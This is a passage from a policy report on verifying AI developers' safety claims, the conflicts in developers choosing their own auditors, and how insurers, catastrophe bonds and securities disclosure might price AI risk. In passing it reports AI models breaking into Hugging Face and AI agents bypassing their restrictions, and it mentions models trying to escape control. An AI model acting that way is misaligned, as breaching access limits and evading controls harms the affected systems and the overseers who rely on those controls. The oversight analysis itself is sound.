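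Cotra's objection is strongest for claims about future models or about what a model would do if it wanted to escape control, and weaker for claims about what a company does now. Suppose a developer says that human experts review 95% of changes to its training system. An auditor could pick 200 changes at random and look for a record of each review. If only 180 had one, the claim would almost certainly be false, since a true rate of 95% would produce a result that low in fewer than one in 200 audits. But confirming the 95% figure wouldn't show that the reviewers notice dangerous changes. To find that out, someone would have to plant dangerous changes and count how many the reviewers caught.

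Auditors could therefore begin with claims about present practices while researchers work on the harder questions. But outsiders may assume that such an audit has answered those questions too. A company could advertise that an independent auditor had confirmed all ten of its safety claims, when the claims covered only whether it kept records and held meetings.

### Who should choose the verifier?

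In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, worries less about outside evaluators' access than about who hires them. Weil is responding to plans for licensed "independent verification organisations". These would compete to certify AI developers, much like the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose.

Several legislatures have considered using outside verifiers to assess AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but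 it failed.

Weil argues that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will prefer lenient ones, as securities issuers preferred lenient rating agencies before 2008, and that competition among verifiers would then lower standards. Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient. Weil answers that this would require officials who can second-guess the verifiers' technical judgements, and that a government with such officials would have less need for private verifiers.

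As with credit ratings, a developer can benefit from shopping around even when every verifier is honest, because if it fails with one, it can try another. Requiring verifiers to report every application to the state, including those the developer withdraws, would at least expose the practice.

Legal shields add to the problem because they give developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate, whereas a developer that can be sued for any harm has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by underestimating it. Weil concedes that this wouldn't work for the most extreme catastrophes, which no insurer could afford to cover.

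So far, developers have chosen their own evaluators in every arrangement described here. The accord leaves the choice to them, and the Illinois law requires the developer to retain the auditor. Anthropic picked Faculty. The Next Web noted in a headline that Anthropic is paying the firm, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that this isn't how it should work.

METR's record counts somewhat against Weil. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and METR still found and reported vulnerabilities. Its report on OpenAI was also unflattering. Evidently, an evaluator with a reputation to protect can criticise the company that invited it. But the companies invited METR for a pilot and an incident investigation, and no certificate was at stake. The rating agencies' judgement suffered most when a favourable grade was worth a lot of money, and a certificate that affects lawsuits, contracts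 or a share sale could be worth far more than a good METR report is today.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers would probably help. Audits in Gujarat suggest this, since random assignment was part of a package that made auditors more honest. However, few organisations know enough to evaluate the leading models, so a regulator assigning them at random would often send a company an evaluator it hadn't worked with before. The company could then review and approve that evaluator's report under the terms Anthropic described in October. A regulator that chose the evaluators would therefore also have to set their publication rights.

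## How insurers and investors price AI risk

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, while a rating agency that makes the same mistake keeps its fee. Suppose tests make a developer's system look safer than it is, and the insurer charges $50,000 a year for a policy that averages $80,000 a year in claims. The insurer then loses an average of $30,000 a year. This exposure to loss is the best argument for using insurance to make AI safer, and it is why Weil prefers insurance to hired verifiers.

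The argument covers only the losses that an insurer has to pay for. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) models the liability of a company whose AI system reads mammograms. In one example, the system reads 50,000 screening examinations a year and misses about 131 cancers. The paper assumes, based on published claim rates, that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, or about 2.6 a year. The insurer gains if the system misses fewer cancers or if fewer of the affected patients sue.

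### How an insurer sets its terms

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects, its expenses and profit, and the cost of keeping money in reserve for a bad year. With the values that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use for their mammography example, the formula is

premium = 1.15 × E + 0.06 × (T − E)

E is the expected cost of claims in a year, and T is the average cost in the worst 5% of years. If E is $100,000 and T is $600,000, the premium is $115,000 + $30,000 = $145,000.

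Now suppose the insurer becomes less sure of the odds. It still expects $100,000 in claims, but thinks the worst years could average $1.6 million. The premium rises by $60,000 to $205,000 because of this uncertainty. A developer can avoid the increase by giving the insurer better evidence, without making its system safer.

Insurers can charge much more to cover unfamiliar dangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay. Insurers told Trout that cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10%. For a limit of $100 million, that is $6 million to $10 million a year instead of $50,000 to $500,000. Some of the difference is due to the danger itself, so the figures don't show how much insurers would charge for uncertainty alone.

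Insurers can also make their customers more careful. A deductible makes the customer pay the first part of each loss. Inspections let an insurer check what a customer has said about its precautions, and a policy can require particular precautions. Exclusions list the losses the insurer won't pay for. They protect the insurer at almost no cost, but also remove its reason to prevent those losses.

### AI cover in 2026

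Most insurance that covers AI failures wasn't written to cover them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in ordinary policies that never mention AI, such as those for cyberattacks or professional mistakes. Insurers call this silent cover and charge nothing extra for it, so careful and careless users of AI pay the same.

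Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard form that removes generative AI from general liability coverage. Several, including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own forms, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such filings.

Specialist insurers sell some of the cover that other policies lack. Their policies pay for losses from made-up AI answers, leaked data or copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and think the largest users of AI will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

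Some insurers want customers to meet a safety standard before insuring them. At least four standards are relevant, and they treat an AI system's invented answers quite differently.

| Standard | What it requires for invented answers | Pass mark for performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Nothing specific, only that the organisation define its own checks | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them | No |
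| STAR for AI | A general check on invalid outputs | No |
| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards, such as citations that users can see | Yes, in tests by a third party |

AIUC-1 belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps to insure AI and employs the lead author of this comparison. The report discloses this conflict of interest. AIUC-1 still looks better suited to pricing than the others because it includes quarterly tests, and a company can satisfy a rule about having checks even if its system works badly. The start-up also revises the standard every quarter. But the standard doesn't cover the developers of the underlying models, and three of those developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use.

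Property insurers set a precedent in 1894 when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Its engineers could set fire to a product and observe the results.

### What underwriters learn from tests

In June 2026 Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), published a report on why insurers struggle to price the risks of AI models. Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, argued that insurers need to know how models behave in practice, and that current benchmarks would have to change a great deal to provide that information.

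Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises the report's criticisms of AI benchmarks. Benchmarks measure performance, but a model with a high score can still make mistakes that lead to lawsuits. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmark material. No benchmark shows whether a fault would affect many customers at once. The best models score close to the maximum on several popular tests, such as 98% on the programming test HumanEval, so insurers can't use those scores to charge one customer more than another.

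The report also complains about access. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted partners because the model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gallagher Re fears that if such releases become normal and exclude independent evaluators, insurers will be left pricing uncertainty instead of risk. This matters more for cyber insurers, who would pay for attacks by people using a model the insurers have never examined, than for a business that wants cover for an ordinary chatbot, which its insurer can test.

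Testing costs don't seem to be the main obstacle. Running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. A policy with a $50 million limit and a 1% premium would bring in $500,000, about a hundred times as much.

Without better tests, insurers may favour well-known developers. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Pocock's concern about "defaulting to scale and brand as proxies for safety". If insurers did this, customers would have a reason to choose the biggest developers, and a fault in one model would cause even more claims at once.

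Underwriters haven't settled on what to ask for instead. At an industry panel reported by The Royal Gazette, Freddie Scarratt, also of Gallagher Re, asked whether underwriters should study past lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Trout and colleagues recommend asking about a system's safeguards and how well the organisation understands and manages AI, then testing the system with deliberate attacks. They propose using the test scores in place of missing claims records.

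No published data seem to show that companies with better answers or scores have smaller AI losses. Such data are hard to collect when policies cover AI risks without mentioning them, because an insurer may record a chatbot's bad advice as an ordinary professional mistake. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records of incidents and claims, as insurers did for anaesthesia. That project used malpractice claims to develop new safety measures, and premiums fell.

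Until then, underwriters may be wrong about how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that underwriters are wrong.

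### A premium that pays for interpretability

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose a discount for systems that people can understand. In their model, interpretability runs from 0 for a black box to 1 for full transparency, and the premium is

P(ζ) = P(0) × (1 − ξ · g(ζ))

ζ (zeta) is the level of interpretability. The function g rises from 0 to 1 as ζ does, and ξ (xi) limits how much people can help. If ξ is 0.5, even full transparency only halves the premium.

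The discount assumes that someone will notice a transparent system's mistakes and stop them before they do harm. An explanation that nobody reads, or that staff read but can't act on, prevents no claims and should earn no discount. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki recommend discounts only for features the insurer can verify.

In their mammography example, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki measure interpretability by the share of scans that a radiologist reviews alongside the AI system. An insurer can check that share, but it would struggle to check whether a developer understands its model. The premium for screening is about $1.3 million before any discount. Having a radiologist review a third of the scans costs about $64,000 and saves about $130,000 in premiums. Reviewing every scan would cost $1.75 million and save about $670,000, so a company that used reviews only to save on premiums would stop at about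 a third. The costs are low at first because Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that radiologists can start with the scans the system is least sure about.

This discount is for human review. A developer that published a list of its model's internal features would not qualify unless the list helped a radiologist find more cancers. In practice, an insurer might give a discount for the list anyway, especially if it made the underwriter feel more confident.

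Their other main result better shows what insurers could do. An AI system that reads mammograms scores each scan, and its owner chooses the threshold above which it flags a scan for a doctor. In a group of women who already have symptoms or abnormal scans, the threshold that maximises accuracy flags only 12% of scans and catches 61% of cancers. The threshold that minimises losses in the worst cases flags 71% and catches 98%. The first threshold carries about four times the risk of severe losses. An insurer that required the second would make the system score worse on accuracy, a common test, but catch far more cancers.

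An insurer can enforce this because the threshold is a single number that the system can log with every decision. Few other safety measures are as easy to check. But the mandate costs some firms more in unnecessary follow-up examinations than it saves them, so the paper recommends some flexibility.

### When being insured is a sign of safety

Customers may take an insurance policy as evidence that somebody competent has checked the AI system. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) examines when that inference is justified by modeling professional firms that use AI and promise to pay if they fail to catch its mistakes.

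Suppose a translation agency promises $100,000 to any client harmed by an error the agency missed. A careful agency has to pay on 1% of jobs and a careless one on 5%, so the promise costs them an average of $1,000 and $5,000 per job. Clients can take the promise as some evidence that an agency is careful, because it costs a careful agency much less. But if an insurer takes over the whole promise and charges each agency $3,000 per job, the promise costs both the same, and clients can't learn from it which agency is careful.

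Bauer proves that the range of contracts over which one promise can distinguish careful firms from careless ones depends on the firm's own capital plus the part of the insurer's capital that the insurer backs with audits. If a firm has $1 million of its own and $10 million from an insurer that never audits, only the firm's $1 million counts. If an audit has a 50% chance of revealing how careful the firm is, $6 million counts, ignoring the insurer's mark-up. So a $50 million policy is weak evidence that a firm is careful unless the insurer has examined the firm closely.

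A developer can also insure itself. Google and Microsoft own captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can issue a real policy, but the group still bears any loss, and no independent party has judged the risk.

### Does insurance reduce harm?

Insured people may take less care because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. Trout reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found that insurance reduced harm in some cases but not in others.

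Research on American drivers found strong evidence that car insurance made them less careful. In another study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became about 30% safer, though safer drivers were also more likely to agree to monitoring. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes led to more of it, but insurance against severe accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to have reduced them. Trout attributes this difference to insurers putting more work into a few large policies than into many small ones, and to the fact that they can't wait until claims come in to learn about catastrophes.

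The most worrying cases involve insurance against lawsuits. Some insurers have focused on teaching employers how to avoid being sued instead of how to treat workers fairly. After cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written report could be used as evidence of negligence. The company is then less likely to fix the problem.

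Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025, based on the history of cyber insurance, that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Cyber insurers have based premiums largely on a company's size and industry, which are easy to verify, instead of on how well it protects itself. If AI insurers do the same, two developers with equal sales will pay equal premiums even if one spends far more on safety.

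*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a reply that the Institute for Law & AI republished, accepts much of this. It argues that even a crude premium is somewhat useful, because a developer that doubles its sales pays more, which gives it a reason to slow down. Insurers can also refuse to cover anyone who lacks a basic precaution, as cyber insurers now do with two-step logins. Trout joined AIUC after finishing the research behind the reply, and AIUC didn't fund that research.

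The reply is right about crude premiums, but such premiums discourage the use of AI in general instead of rewarding safer AI. A hospital that uses a safer diagnostic system widely would pay more than one that uses a less safe system in a single ward. Basic requirements are more promising, as long as they prevent harm and an insurer can check that they are met.

Cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers' claims came to 32.4% of their premiums. This shows they charged enough overall to cover claims, but not that they charged safer customers less.

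Nuclear insurance is the best evidence for optimism about insurers' ability to price risk. American Nuclear Insurers employs its own engineers, inspects power plants and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Its ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports and with a private index of plant safety. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' rate means one accident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. A later analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

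Some of that accuracy may have been luck, since premiums include a charge for uncertainty, which raises the accident rate they imply. Nuclear insurers also had advantages that AI insurers lack. American law gave them a single market to share, made it clear who was liable and capped payouts. Reactors also change slowly, while the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months.

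### Why catastrophes escape pricing

Insurers have no claims records from which to price the risk that an AI system helps start an epidemic or shuts down a power grid. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

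AI failures may also happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and has less than a 1% chance of paying more than $18 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and fail only when it does, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. Keeping another $990 million available at a cost of 6% a year would add about $59 million to the premiums.

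Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. This might keep ordinary cover affordable, but it would leave uninsured the failures that could do the most damage at once. Insurers would also need detailed logs to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how a customer set it up.

A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer has to lose, so the developer has no financial reason to insure the excess. Trout and colleagues estimate that a loss in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, and that governments would have to take on most of the risk beyond that.

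In the 2025 paper, Trout proposes requiring each of the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, without using captives. Insurers might refuse to sell that much, so the developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses, and this one could borrow engineers from its members. But the mutual would have to criticise the companies that own it, and they would all benefit from a reassuring estimate until something went wrong. Trout relies partly on a high financial strength rating to keep the insurer honest, so the arrangement would again depend partly on rating agencies.

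### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection for three years. Investors deposit $100 million with a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The insurer pays them, say, 8% a year on top of the interest. If a defined event (the trigger) occurs, the insurer gets the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is deposited at the start, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay.

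Alphabet, Google's parent company, arranged earthquake cover this way in 2020, and insurers have sold bonds covering cyberattacks since 2023. Trout and colleagues list such bonds for AI catastrophes among the ideas worth exploring. Their price could be useful, because investors who thought the yearly chance of losing their money was 10% wouldn't accept an 8% return. But the price would reflect the chance that the bond's trigger is met, which may be quite different from the chance of a disaster.

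The World Bank's pandemic bonds are a good warning. The bank issued $320 million of them in 2017 to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing, partly because their terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bonds paid out for COVID-19 only in April 2020, because they required at least 12 weeks to pass after an outbreak began.

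A trigger for AI would be harder to write because no instrument records whether an AI system caused a disaster, whereas an earthquake bond can use seismometer readings. Suppose a bond pays if a panel finds that one AI failure caused $10 billion of damage. It would pay nothing if two failures caused $6 billion each, or if missing logs left the panel unsure what had happened. Insurers had a similar dispute after September 11 over whether the attacks on the two towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

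A trigger can also be met without a disaster. If a bond paid out after 50 reported cases of agents bypassing their restrictions, a developer could reach 50 just by searching its logs more thoroughly. Investors would lose money because the developer had found and reported more cases, so they would probably prefer to back developers that searched less thoroughly.

### What developers tell investors

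Publicly traded companies have to describe the main risks to their business. Microsoft has warned in its annual reports for years that AI algorithms may be flawed and that training data may be biased or insufficient. Alphabet has said in its reports that AI can raise ethical, technological and legal problems. Such warnings protect a company if something goes wrong, but they don't include the likelihood of a problem or the results of safety tests on the company's models, so an investor couldn't use them to estimate the spread of outcomes in the risk-adjusted value formula.

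If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, selective disclosure could become riskier for them. American securities law forbids half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because they leave out something important. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that complete silence doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule, but that half-truths can. The law on the documents for a new share sale is stricter, since investors can also sue if the company leaves out required facts. A developer could therefore face lawsuits if it told investors about 18 safety tests its model had passed but left out two alarming failures. However, the omission would have to matter to investors, and it may not if the danger falls mostly on other people.

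There is little evidence on whether markets react to safety. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no share price to fall. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement. The mistake put nobody in danger, but investors seem to have worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. A reaction like that encourages a company to catch up at least as much as to be cautious.

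Investors could learn more from a developer's insurance than from its general warnings. The developer could disclose how much cover it has, what the policies exclude, what premiums it pays and how much of each loss it bears itself. Investors should also ask who the insurer is, because $1 billion of cover from a captive, an insurer the developer owns, would still leave the developer's shareholders to pay.
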